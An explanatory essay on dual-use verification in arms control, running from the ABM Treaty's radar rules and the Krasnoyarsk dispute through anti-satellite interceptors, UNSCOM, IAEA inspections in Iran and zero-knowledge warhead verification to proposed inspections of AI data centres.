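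Nobody has settled who should control the technology. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), which advises the US government on space, proposed an international agency whose members would keep their sensitive components separate and share only safer contributions, such as logistics and money. This would slow the spread of dangerous knowledge but make it harder for members to check what each other's components could do. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Clarifying the Planetary Defense Mission* (2021) instead recommended that Congress give the US Space Force the job of preparing forces for planetary defense. Other countries would find it harder to tell a deflection mission from a weapon if a military ran it.

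Space agencies and private groups will face a practical test of restraint in April 2029, when the asteroid Apophis passes about 38,000 kilometres from Earth's centre. Boley and Byers expect the publicity to tempt private groups to launch their own missions, as demonstrations or for attention. Because Apophis has many keyholes, they want space agencies to modify some missions and severely limit others, even if that means losing some science.

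## Warning radars and missile defences

Nobody has built an asteroid defence, so detailed rules for one haven't been needed, but the United States and the Soviet Union did need them for missile defence. Both countries relied on large radars to warn them of nuclear attack and would not give them up, but such radars could also help to shoot missiles down. The two governments tried to separate these uses in law in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty.

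### One radar, several jobs

Warheads from a long-range missile spend most of their flight coasting through space on paths much like those of satellites in low orbit, so a radar that can detect one can usually detect the other. To give warning, a radar only has to detect the warheads and roughly estimate their path. To guide interceptors, it must also track many objects precisely and send the results to the launchers quickly.

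The basic requirement for all these jobs is searching a lot of sky at long range. The range R at which a radar can do this follows roughly

R⁴ ∝ P × A × (σ × t / Ω)

where P is the average power it emits, A the area of its antenna, σ how strongly the target reflects, t the time allowed for one sweep and Ω the patch of sky to cover. The fourth power appears because the signal spreads out on the way to the target and the echo spreads out again on the way back. A bigger antenna also makes a narrower beam, which puts more energy on each target but needs more pointings to cover the same sky. These two effects cancel, leaving power multiplied by area. A radar needs 16 times as much of this product to see twice as far.

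Wavelength matters a great deal for guiding interceptors, even though it does not appear in the formula. A beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. At 150 megahertz the wavelength is 2 metres, so a 40-metre antenna makes a beam about 100 kilometres wide at a range of 2,000 kilometres. At ten times the frequency, the same antenna makes a beam 10 kilometres wide. Radars can locate a target to within a fraction of the beam's width, but the higher frequency still gives a much more accurate track.

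The most worrying type of radar in 1972 was the phased array, which steers its beam electronically in milliseconds instead of turning the antenna. It can therefore track many targets at once, which is useful for warning and essential for defending against hundreds of warheads.

### How a shield can help an attacker

A missile defence too small to stop a full attack can still be valuable to a country that strikes first. Richard Nixon, who signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, later said that missile defences could "provide a shield so that you could use the sword". Suppose a country can intercept 80 warheads and its enemy has 1,000. If the enemy strikes first with all of them, 920 get through, so the interceptors make little difference. If the country with the interceptors strikes first and destroys nine-tenths of the enemy's warheads, the enemy has only 100 left to retaliate with, and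 the interceptors reduce these to 20.

The example depends on destroying most of the enemy's weapons before launch, which is very hard if many are on submarines. Supporters of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme he began in 1983, drew the opposite conclusion about partial defences, arguing that a modest shield would protect some American missiles and leave a Soviet attacker less sure of success. This is a good argument for defending missile silos, but a weaker one for defending the whole country, because that would also protect cities, and Jervis counted protecting cities as offensive.

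A rival can also respond by building more warheads. Early Soviet missile defences in the 1960s were a significant reason the United States decided to put several warheads on each missile, and the Soviets then did the same.

### The rules of 1972

In Article I of the ABM Treaty, each side promised not to build missile defences for "the territory of its country" and "not to provide a base for such a defense". Article III allowed each side two exceptions, one site around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, each with at most 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country.

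The promise not to provide a base was the difficult part because it covered equipment with other uses. The negotiators addressed this in further articles and in the accompanying *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972).

| Subject | Wording | What an outsider had to observe |
|---|---|---|
| New warning radars | Article VI(b): only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward" | Where the building stood and which way it faced |
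| Large phased arrays | Agreed Statement F: no "potential" above three million, with exceptions | The antenna's area and the power of its signals |
| Air defences and other systems | Article VI(a): no "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and no testing "in an ABM mode" | Tests, mostly at known ranges |
| Missile defences that move or orbit | Article V: none that are "sea-based, air-based, space-based, or mobile land-based" | Tests and deployments |

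An outward-facing radar on the border detects missiles as they approach, but it cannot track them to targets in the interior. Such radars therefore contribute little to defending those targets, according to an introduction printed with the treaty text. They are also easy to destroy early in a war, so a planner would hesitate to build a national defence around them.

"Potential" in Agreed Statement F means average power in watts multiplied by antenna area in square metres, the same product as in the range formula. A radar emitting 10 kilowatts through a 300-square-metre antenna, about 17 metres on a side, would be exactly at the limit. Phased arrays above the limit were legal at permitted defence sites and test ranges, and as warning radars on the border. Two further exceptions covered radars for verifying treaties and radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space". The negotiators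 set no limit on the location, direction or power of radars in these two categories.

The rule on testing needed clarifying. The Americans worried that some of the Soviet Union's thousands of air-defence interceptors could be upgraded into missile defences. In April 1972 the American delegation listed what it would count as missile-defence tests, such as firing an air-defence missile at a target that flew like a long-range missile. The Soviets did not agree to the list. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence noticed a Soviet air-defence radar operating during missile-defence tests at Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Americans complained in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum the treaty had created for such questions, and the activity soon stopped.

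In 1978 the two sides defined "tested in an ABM mode" in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement*. A radar met the definition if, for example, it tracked a strategic missile and guided an interceptor towards it. They also promised not to test air defences and missile defences at the same range at the same time. But the definition did not apply to warning radars or space-tracking radars, which had to watch missiles and satellites to do their permitted jobs.

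### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite found a large phased-array radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) placed it more than 465 miles (about 750 kilometres) from the nearest border, with Mongolia. The radar faced across some 4,000 kilometres of Soviet territory, including missile fields. If it was a warning radar, its location and orientation both violated Article VI(b).

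The Soviets said the radar was for tracking satellites, which would have made it legal. The Americans pointed out that it closely resembled other Soviet warning radars and that its antennas were tilted to watch for objects coming over the horizon. It also filled a large gap in the Soviet warning network, and nobody could offer a convincing reason to track satellites from that site with that orientation.

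At least one Soviet official privately agreed with them. In a December 1986 reference note, Katayev (1986), an arms control specialist on the Communist Party's central staff, wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the article because its antenna faced inward. He said it was meant to cover the approach of missiles from the north-east, but noted that the Americans had received "numerous explanations" about the control of space.

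The Soviet government spent the next three years trying to get something in return for giving up the radar. In November 1987 six senior officials, including the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, sent the leadership a memorandum, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They suggested halting work on the radar if the Americans did the same at one in Britain. As a last resort, they proposed dismantling Krasnoyarsk's equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. In August 1988, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a Soviet representative informally proposed that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in deep space.

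Instructions to the American delegation, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, called for demolishing both of the radar's buildings and blowing up their foundations. Large radars took years to build, longer than any other part of a national missile defence, and the treaty relied on that delay to provide warning. Removing only the electronics would have left the slowest part of the work finished and shortened the time needed to break out of the treaty.

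In September 1989, Shevardnadze told the US Secretary of State that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, put there for convenience and to save money (Arms Control Wonk, 2019). A legal site would have meant building one or even two radars in the north-east, far from the main transport routes. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. He implied that the military had misled the civilian leadership. That may be partly true, but Katayev had set out the facts almost three years earlier.

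The Soviets broke the rule by building the Krasnoyarsk radar, but probably without seeking the capability that the rule was meant to prevent. The US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, argued in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Carlucci to the President's Assistant* that the radar could supply a key element of a nationwide missile defence, but the physical evidence suggests otherwise. Members of an American congressional team that visited in 1987 found shoddy construction, ordinary windows and a reliance on outside power, so the radar would not survive a nuclear battle. It reportedly used a frequency of about 150 megahertz, less than a tenth of that of modern radars for guiding interceptors, and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere could easily blind it. The CIA reportedly judged it "not well designed" for missile defence.

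### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviets, in turn, objected to new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. The United States had operated warning radars at both sites since before the treaty, but in the 1980s it began replacing them with phased arrays, and the one at Thule was working by 1987. Neither site was on the edge of American territory. The new Fylingdales radar would have three faces and see in every direction, so the requirement that a radar be "oriented outward" is hard to apply to it.

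The Americans answered that they were modernising stations that the treaty did not restrict. Article VII permitted the modernisation of "ABM systems or their components", but the American case depended on these radars being neither. The Soviets replied that the new equipment belonged to a type that the treaty specially restricted.

The treaty's American negotiators disagreed about whether the radars at Thule and Fylingdales violated it. Gerard Smith, who led the delegation, thought both were probable violations, while his colleague Sidney Graybeal defended them. Their legal adviser, John Rhinelander, rated Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70 on a scale where 100 was the clearest possible violation. Both radars were too far from the United States to help much in defending it, so they posed little more danger than Krasnoyarsk. But the United States wanted a more generous reading of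 Article VI for Thule than the literal one it had insisted on for Krasnoyarsk.

While the ABM Treaty was still in force, a radar began operating at Vardø in northern Norway. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says US Radar Violates ABM Treaty* quoted a Russian defence official, Leonid Ivashov, who was confident that the radar's main purpose was missile defence. American and Norwegian officials said that it only tracked space debris. The Soviet Union had defended its Krasnoyarsk radar in essentially the same way, and the treaty's exemption for space tracking included no agreed test that outsiders could use to judge either claim.

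### What satellites could see

Krasnoyarsk was easy to judge because the rule concerned a building's position and direction. Analysts did not need to know what the Soviets intended or how the electronics worked. Article XII also forbade both sides to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites or deliberately hide things from them. By 1987 outsiders could check too, and Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that a defence magazine had published a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to support the American claim.

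Detection was still slow. Construction had begun around 1979, so the satellites took roughly four years to find a structure ten storeys high. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* gave 1987 as the year the radar was expected to be working, which left about four more years to respond. A faster breach might be complete before anyone noticed it. In 1975 the Soviets had taken apart a different missile-defence radar, the Flat Twin, and moved it from Kazakhstan to the Pacific coast within months.

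Other parts of the treaty depended on things that satellites could not photograph. By the late 1980s the Americans were developing infrared telescopes to take over much of the radars' work. Such a sensor may be a few metres across or less, emits no signal that reveals its location, and can go into service fairly quickly once a prototype works. American officials argued that the first of a planned series of warning satellites would be legal because its computers and communications would not be good enough to direct interceptors. They may have been right, but the Soviets could not have checked this from the ground, and better computers could have made the claim false.

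The treaty's negotiators also never agreed on how to distinguish short-range missiles from strategic ones. Defences against short-range missiles were legal, so each side could improve them towards the forbidden capability without clearly violating the treaty.

The treaty ended because President George W. Bush wanted a defence against smaller nuclear powers, not because of Krasnoyarsk. He gave notice in December 2001. The United States left on 13 June 2002, according to *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, an entry on the Atomic Archive website.

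### Interceptors that can destroy satellites

A missile interceptor can destroy a satellite without reaching orbit. It only has to rise into the satellite's path, and the satellite's own speed of nearly 8 kilometres per second does most of the damage. Ignoring air resistance, an interceptor that finishes its burn at 3 kilometres per second and flies straight up coasts to about 500 kilometres. At 4.5 kilometres per second it reaches about 1,200 kilometres, high enough to threaten many satellites in low orbit.

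Satellites are also easier targets than warheads. Missile defenders may face hundreds of warheads and decoys within minutes, at a time the enemy chooses. An attacker can track a satellite's predictable orbit for weeks and choose when to strike. An interceptor that would be unreliable in a nuclear war may therefore be an effective anti-satellite weapon.

The United States demonstrated this in February 2008, when a navy cruiser in the Pacific destroyed a failed American spy satellite at a height of about 250 kilometres. The cruiser fired an SM-3, an interceptor built to stop shorter-range missiles. The government said it wanted to keep the satellite's tank of toxic fuel from reaching the ground, but many observers suspected it also wanted to answer China, which had destroyed one of its own satellites a year earlier. Engineers had adapted the interceptor within weeks, mainly by changing software,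 so the breakout time of a ship armed with SM-3s was at most a matter of weeks for satellites at that height.

The ABM Treaty would not have settled the matter even if it had still applied, because it limited defences against strategic missiles but left anti-satellite weapons legal, and neither side had treated shots at orbiting objects as tests in an ABM mode. In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and the UN General Assembly called on other countries to do the same. These steps should reduce debris, but a navy can still test the same interceptors against missiles and so improve its ability to hit satellites.

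### Spacecraft that inspect, repair or remove satellites

A spacecraft that refuels satellites or clears away dead ones must be able to approach a satellite, match its speed and take hold of it. The same abilities could also be used to disable a satellite against its owner's wishes. The Soviets raised this problem about the Space Shuttle in the 1970s, and it has become a practical one now that spacecraft perform such services. In 2020 an American company's spacecraft, MEV-1, docked with an ageing communications satellite and took over its steering. In early 2022 the Chinese spacecraft Shijian-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of the way of working ones.

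Design does little to separate debris removal from offensive capability. A debris remover has to handle a tumbling object that cannot cooperate, so it could seize somebody else's satellite more easily than a repair craft that needs a prepared docking port could. Requiring such a port would technically separate repair from offensive capability, but it would rule out removing most existing debris.

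A spacecraft's behaviour is more informative about its purpose than its design. An operator can publish its flight plan and show that the target's owner has agreed to the approach. Without these steps, even a close inspection is ambiguous. In 2020 American officials complained that two Russian spacecraft were following an American spy satellite, and later accused Russia of firing a projectile from one of them. Russia described its craft as an inspector.

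The American analyst Brian Chow has proposed limiting how many foreign spacecraft may stay close to a country's satellites at once. Like Article VI(b), this would restrict position, so nobody would have to prove what a spacecraft is for. But a spacecraft can change position much faster than a radar in Siberia can. One that keeps a legal distance today may need only hours to close it, and the satellite's owner might have time only to protest.

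### Missile defence in orbit

Article V of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned missile defences in space, and no treaty has replaced that ban since the United States withdrew in 2002. The Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons in orbit but not interceptors that destroy their targets by collision. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a defence of the whole United States, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. They would hit missiles in the boost phase, the three to five minutes when their main rockets are burning.

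Space-based interceptors are an expensive defence because each can cover only a small area. If an interceptor has two minutes to reach a missile and averages 4 kilometres per second, it can cover a circle of about 480 kilometres in radius, or one seven-hundredth of Earth's surface. Satellites in low orbit cannot stay above a launch site, so a country would need around 700 interceptors in evenly spread orbits to keep one within reach. Stopping ten missiles launched together from one place would require several thousand. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that a constellation able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

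Attacking satellites would take fewer of the same interceptors, because the attacker could wait until one came within range of its target. A constellation too small to stop a Russian missile attack could still threaten Russian satellites in low orbit, including any that were part of a Russian defence.

Golden Dome was still in development at the start of 2026. In 2025 Congress provided $5.6 billion for intercepting missiles from space and in the boost phase, and in November the US Space Force awarded its first contracts for prototype interceptors. Trump's target date for a working system was January 2029. In January 2026 he called Greenland, the site of the disputed Thule radar, vital to the project.

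In a joint statement in May 2025, Russia and China had already called the plan "deeply destabilizing" and accused the United States of denying the link between offensive and defensive weapons. They also objected to plans for destroying missiles before launch. Trump's order includes that aim, which makes the complaint harder to dismiss, since a defence that begins by striking missiles on the ground is difficult to tell from a first strike. China's foreign ministry added that the project had a strongly offensive character and could turn space into a battlefield.

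Russia and China both have an interest in making this objection. Russia maintains a missile defence around Moscow, and both countries have destroyed their own satellites with ground-launched missiles, China in 2007 and Russia in 2021. But the objection does not depend on trusting either government, because it follows from what the interceptors could do.

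## Inspections that can also supply targets

American satellites photographed the Krasnoyarsk radar without anyone entering the Soviet Union. Satellite images reveal much less about a centrifuge hall or a warhead store, so checking limits on these usually requires letting foreign inspectors inside. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its doors are, which could help someone target it.

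Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons is that the openness this requires could help an enemy. In their view, fear of cheating is not enough to explain the rarity of agreements, because a state can always prove its honesty by opening itself to inspection.

### How much an inspection may reveal

Coe and Vaynman model two states. One could arm in secret, and the other could respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or building weapons of its own. Both would save money and reduce risk by making a deal in which the first stays unarmed and the second offers it better terms on whatever they are disputing. The deal lasts only if neither side gains by breaking it. Inspections must therefore catch cheating often enough to deter the first state, but not reveal so much that the second would rather attack than keep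 its word. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement. More openness makes the transparency requirement easier to meet and the security requirement harder.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an inspection deal is worth 20 to the host and 30 to the inspecting state, compared with no deal. A host that cheats gains 80 if nobody notices and nothing if it is caught. If inspections catch cheating with probability p, cheating is worth 80 × (1 − p), so the host stays honest only if p is at least 75 per cent. An attack would be worth −10 to the inspecting state if it learnt nothing from inspections. Every ten percentage points of detection probability add 5 to that value at an isolated civil plant and 8 at a plant inside a military base, where inspectors see more that is useful for an attack.

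| Chance of catching cheating | Value of cheating to the host | Value of attacking, civil plant | Value of attacking, military base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| 75% | 20 | 27.5 | 50 |
| 80% | 16 | 30 | 54 |
| 90% | 8 | 35 | 62 |

At the civil plant, a deal works if inspections catch between 75 and 80 per cent of cheating. At the military base, no level of inspection works, because inspections must catch 75 per cent of cheating to deter the host, but the inspecting state prefers to attack once they catch more than 50 per cent. In the full model, the states also bargain over terms, and the host can expel the inspectors before it starts to arm. These additions change the thresholds, but there may still be no level of inspection that satisfies both sides.

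In the model, if inspections gave the inspecting state no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, no matter how tempting cheating was or how slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a host that cheats leaves both sides no worse off than they would have been without a deal. Informational separation would therefore remove the obstacle if anyone could achieve it.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst when the limited item is small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and when it is kept near other secrets. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this expectation. Battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could count them, so the great powers limited them without inspections. They could not do the same for aircraft and armies. France wanted inspectors, but Britain refused, partly because inspections would have revealed how small its stocks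 were and made its promise to defend France look empty.

The theory explains these cases well, but some of its claims are broad. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though nobody knows how much of that spending the trade-off caused. They also give domestic politics a minor role, whereas Vaynman argues in a later book, as summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that political upheaval at home can itself make an agreement possible.

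### UNSCOM in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up UNSCOM, a special commission to find and dismantle Iraq's banned weapons programmes. Iraq put its Special Security Office, which also guarded Saddam Hussein, in charge of hiding them. Anyone who learnt how the office moved documents around therefore also learnt how it protected the president. The palaces where he lived were also big enough to conceal weapons work.

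UNSCOM began listening to the Iraqi security forces' radios to find out what they were hiding. According to Time, Scott Ritter, a former US Marine and leading inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence service to supply the scanners. Inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) describes how couriers took the recordings to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, thought the backpacks were too dangerous, and the Americans took over the operation. In a Boston Globe report reposted by Global Policy Forum, Ritter said the Americans had "bullied their way in" and had not given UNSCOM a single briefing on the results by the time he resigned in August 1998. In the same report, Butler denied that he had let them take charge.

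UNSCOM's leaders knew about the scanners and had a reason to use them, but they did not know about a second operation, which Gellman reported in the Washington Post in March 1999. UNSCOM watched distant sites with remote video cameras, and the American technicians who installed the system hid antennas in it to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The messages had nothing to do with banned weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. The White House and the State Department would not comment directly.

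American officials partly admitted to the first operation. In Lippman and Goshko (1999), *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, they called the intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' work and denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. Some stronger claims have weaker support. Ritter wrote that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, but CBS News noted that he offered no proof for some of his claims. The World Socialist Web Site's *UN inspectors in Iraq helped spy for the CIA* (1999) states that the inspectors' intelligence was used to help choose targets for the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, but the outlet is partisan and the officials did not admit to this.

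Iraq banned inspections after the bombing. The Arms Control Association thought the reports of spying might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and the Security Council had to look for a new monitoring system. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. Its officials mainly obstructed visits to the palaces and the security office, where openness put the regime most at risk, and senior Americans took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

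Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. This probably overstates the trade-off's role, because Iraq planned to restart its programmes after sanctions ended and so had another reason to keep inspectors away from its files and scientists. But the trade-off was real, and UNSCOM shows how easily a neutral inspectorate can fail to remove it. In principle, a third party can see everything and report only whether the host is complying. UNSCOM, however, depended on member states for its equipment, technicians and analysts, and one of those states was trying to bring down the Iraqi government.

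### Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency

Iran has accused the IAEA of passing on information that was then used against the country. The public evidence for this is far weaker than for UNSCOM, where American officials confirmed some of the allegations. The IAEA's inspection agreements require it to protect confidential information, and it says it does.

The agency's normal reports could be dangerous to Iran even if it never leaked anything. In November 2025 its Board of Governors asked for regular reports on the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment level of Iran's enriched uranium, along with an inventory of centrifuges, according to a Persian text of the agency's latest report that the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). The United States sits on the Board and had bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities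 in June 2025, so an accurate report to the Board would have given it something close to a list of targets.

Israel had begun the bombing on 13 June 2025, a day after the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The agency halted its inspections at once and withdrew its staff by the end of the month. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violated international law and the agency's own statute. In July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo in September on how inspections would restart, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed its resolution.

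A second war began on 28 February 2026, and bombs again hit nuclear sites. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reported. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station that month but could not enter the other key facilities. In a report of 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use.

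Iran told the IAEA that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat is lifted, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ends permanently and Iran's other conditions are met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Grossi has asked for small technical steps instead.

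The agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, but since then it has not been able to determine where the material is or how much remains. It has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the attacks began. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location, so it cannot have passed that location on.

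A government hiding a bomb programme would refuse inspections in the same way as one that feared air strikes. Iraq's behaviour is a reason not to treat refusal as proof of guilt, but Iran had far more nuclear material to hide than Iraq did, and it may have had both motives.

The strikes also weaken part of Coe and Vaynman's argument, because the plants monitored under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were themselves the targets in 2025. The deal opened Iran's reactors and centrifuge plants to close monitoring but left out military bases. Coe and Vaynman defended it on the grounds that inspecting civil plants would reveal little else of military value.

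### Showing an inspector only one thing

Sensors can sometimes replace direct observation by inspectors. When the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Americans first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. They later realised that they could not accept this themselves, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and other secrets. The final treaty provided for narrower inspections. Coe and Vaynman describe a sensor at a missile factory that detected whether departing missiles were of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

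Warheads are harder to check, because the radiation that proves one genuine also reveals its design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a box of electronics that measures the warhead and displays only a pass or a fail. The host fears that the box hides a recorder, and the inspector fears that it hides a switch that passes fakes. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the barriers make the equipment too complex for either side to certify easily.

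*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014) proposes a way to verify warheads without collecting secret information about them. The method adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that shows a statement is true without revealing why. An earlier paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describes the procedure in detail.

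The inspector first needs a genuine warhead as a template for comparison. She chooses one at random at a deployment site, where a fake is least likely. It then travels in a sealed container to a dedicated facility, along with the warheads she wants to check.

A machine fires neutrons through each container towards an array of detectors. The detectors hold superheated droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, and they contain no electronics for anyone to tamper with. The bubble counts by themselves would form an image of the warhead, with fewer bubbles behind its denser parts.

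The host prevents this by preloading each detector with bubbles. The two sides agree on a total per detector, such as 1,000. If the host expects 300 new bubbles behind a dense part, it preloads 700, and if it expects 800 behind a thinner part, it preloads 200. After the measurement, every detector holds about 1,000 bubbles, so the image is blank.

A host with a fake warhead could try to preload the detectors with bubbles to hide the difference between the fake and a real one. To prevent this, the host must supply the detectors in identically loaded pairs, and the inspector decides which of each pair goes behind the template and which behind the warhead under test. Suppose the fake lets through enough neutrons for 500 bubbles where a real warhead would produce 300. To make both detectors end with 1,000, the host would have to preload 500 bubbles in the fake's detector and 700 in the template's.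 If the inspector swaps them, the fake's detector ends with 1,200 and the template's with 800, and she sees that something is wrong. The host has an even chance of guessing one choice correctly and a 1 in 32 chance of guessing five in a row. In slides, Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

Even random noise could reveal the secret. Neutron counts vary by roughly the square root of their average, so a count of 300 new bubbles would vary by about 17 and a count of 800 by about 28. If the preloads were exact, an inspector who repeated the measurement could recover the image from the size of the variation. The host therefore has to give the preloads the same kind of randomness, known as Poisson noise. The sum of two Poisson counts is also Poisson, so a total averaging 1,000 varies by about 32 no matter how much of it came from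 the warhead.

Glaser and colleagues simulated the test with a harmless object containing rings of tungsten, then replaced the tungsten with lead to represent a fake. With a threshold that wrongly failed 5 per cent of genuine objects, readings from 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99 per cent of the fakes. The inspector would retest any object that failed. The preloads keep an honest host from revealing anything, but a host who presents mismatched objects loses that protection.

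In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues then showed in a laboratory that real bubble detectors could confirm that two objects matched without revealing their shape or composition. A treaty would also need a very steady neutron source and a way to prevent anyone from telling old bubbles from new ones, a problem that Glaser raised in Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*.

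*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* describes another system, which hides the warhead's composition behind a filter. Inspectors could still work out an upper limit on the amount of nuclear material, but adding a kilogram or two of plutonium to the filter would make that limit useless to them. According to *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, researchers have not yet fully worked out an optimal method.

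Zero-knowledge tests protect a warhead's design much better than its location, so they are very useful to a government that fears its designs will be copied but less useful to one that fears its warheads will be bombed. Someone still has to visit a deployment site to choose the template, and the inspectors know which facility receives the warheads.

### Giving everyone the same data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is not in force, but its monitoring network is already running, with around 300 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactivity. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which makes the data available to all member states, so any member can check the centre's conclusions. In Iraq, by contrast, only a few governments heard the recordings, not the whole Security Council.

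Sharing works here because the data would help an attacker very little. They show the location and strength of an explosion, and the stations can collect them from far away. The same policy would be disastrous for Iran's uranium because it would give every government the location. The network cannot always distinguish a small nuclear test from a conventional explosion or an earthquake. Once in force, the treaty would allow inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres around a suspicious event, and the host would again have to worry about what they saw.

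### Inspecting AI data centres

Governments have not agreed to limit AI training, but researchers are already designing inspections for such a limit. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests these inspections will be difficult. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, and the same chips can serve ordinary customers. An outsider can see the building and its power lines but not what the chips are computing. The building also holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model.

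*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm. Confirming each one would put different secrets at risk.

| What inspectors must confirm | What they could learn on the way | How designers hope to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The host trained and ran the models it declared | Weights, code and training data | Re-run samples in a sealed facility that both sides guard |
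| Those models obey the agreed rule | What the models can do, including dangerous things | Run the tests in the same facility and release only the result |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | Workloads, internal network and physical security | Give inspectors fingerprints of the data instead of the data |
| There are no hidden data centres | Where every large site is | Very little, because the location is the answer |

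The last claim implies that informational separation is almost impossible, whether inspectors rely on satellite images, intelligence or checks of where each chip is. Baker and colleagues note that the known locations could also "inform enforcement actions". The largest data centres are hard to hide, so a state planning sabotage may gain little from a list of them. Details of a site's guards, power supply and cooling would be more useful.

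*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from military sites, which would address Coe and Vaynman's worry about neighbouring secrets. It also describes keeping a model's weights at a few closely monitored locations as the most promising way to track all of the model's use. That makes checking easier, but it also means an attacker would need to hit fewer places.

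*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway through which all of a data centre's traffic would have to pass. The gateway would compute a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the host would keep the data. Later the inspectors could pick hashes at random and require the host to send the matching data to a sealed facility, which would check it against the hash and re-run the computation without showing the inspectors the data. If the host had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would find at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time, however much traffic there was.

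The gateway raises the same problem of trust as an information barrier, and Cankaya and colleagues also try to solve it physically. A passive splitter copies the light going to the inspectors, so the host can confirm that it carries nothing except hashes. A dishonest host might smuggle results out in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers, so the gateway would reset the timing and replace the header values with random numbers that neither side controls alone. This would make the results of a secret computation hard to get out, but it would not stop the computation. Because the gateway would work only if somebody also watched the building for other cables and hidden transmitters, it protects the data much better than the site.

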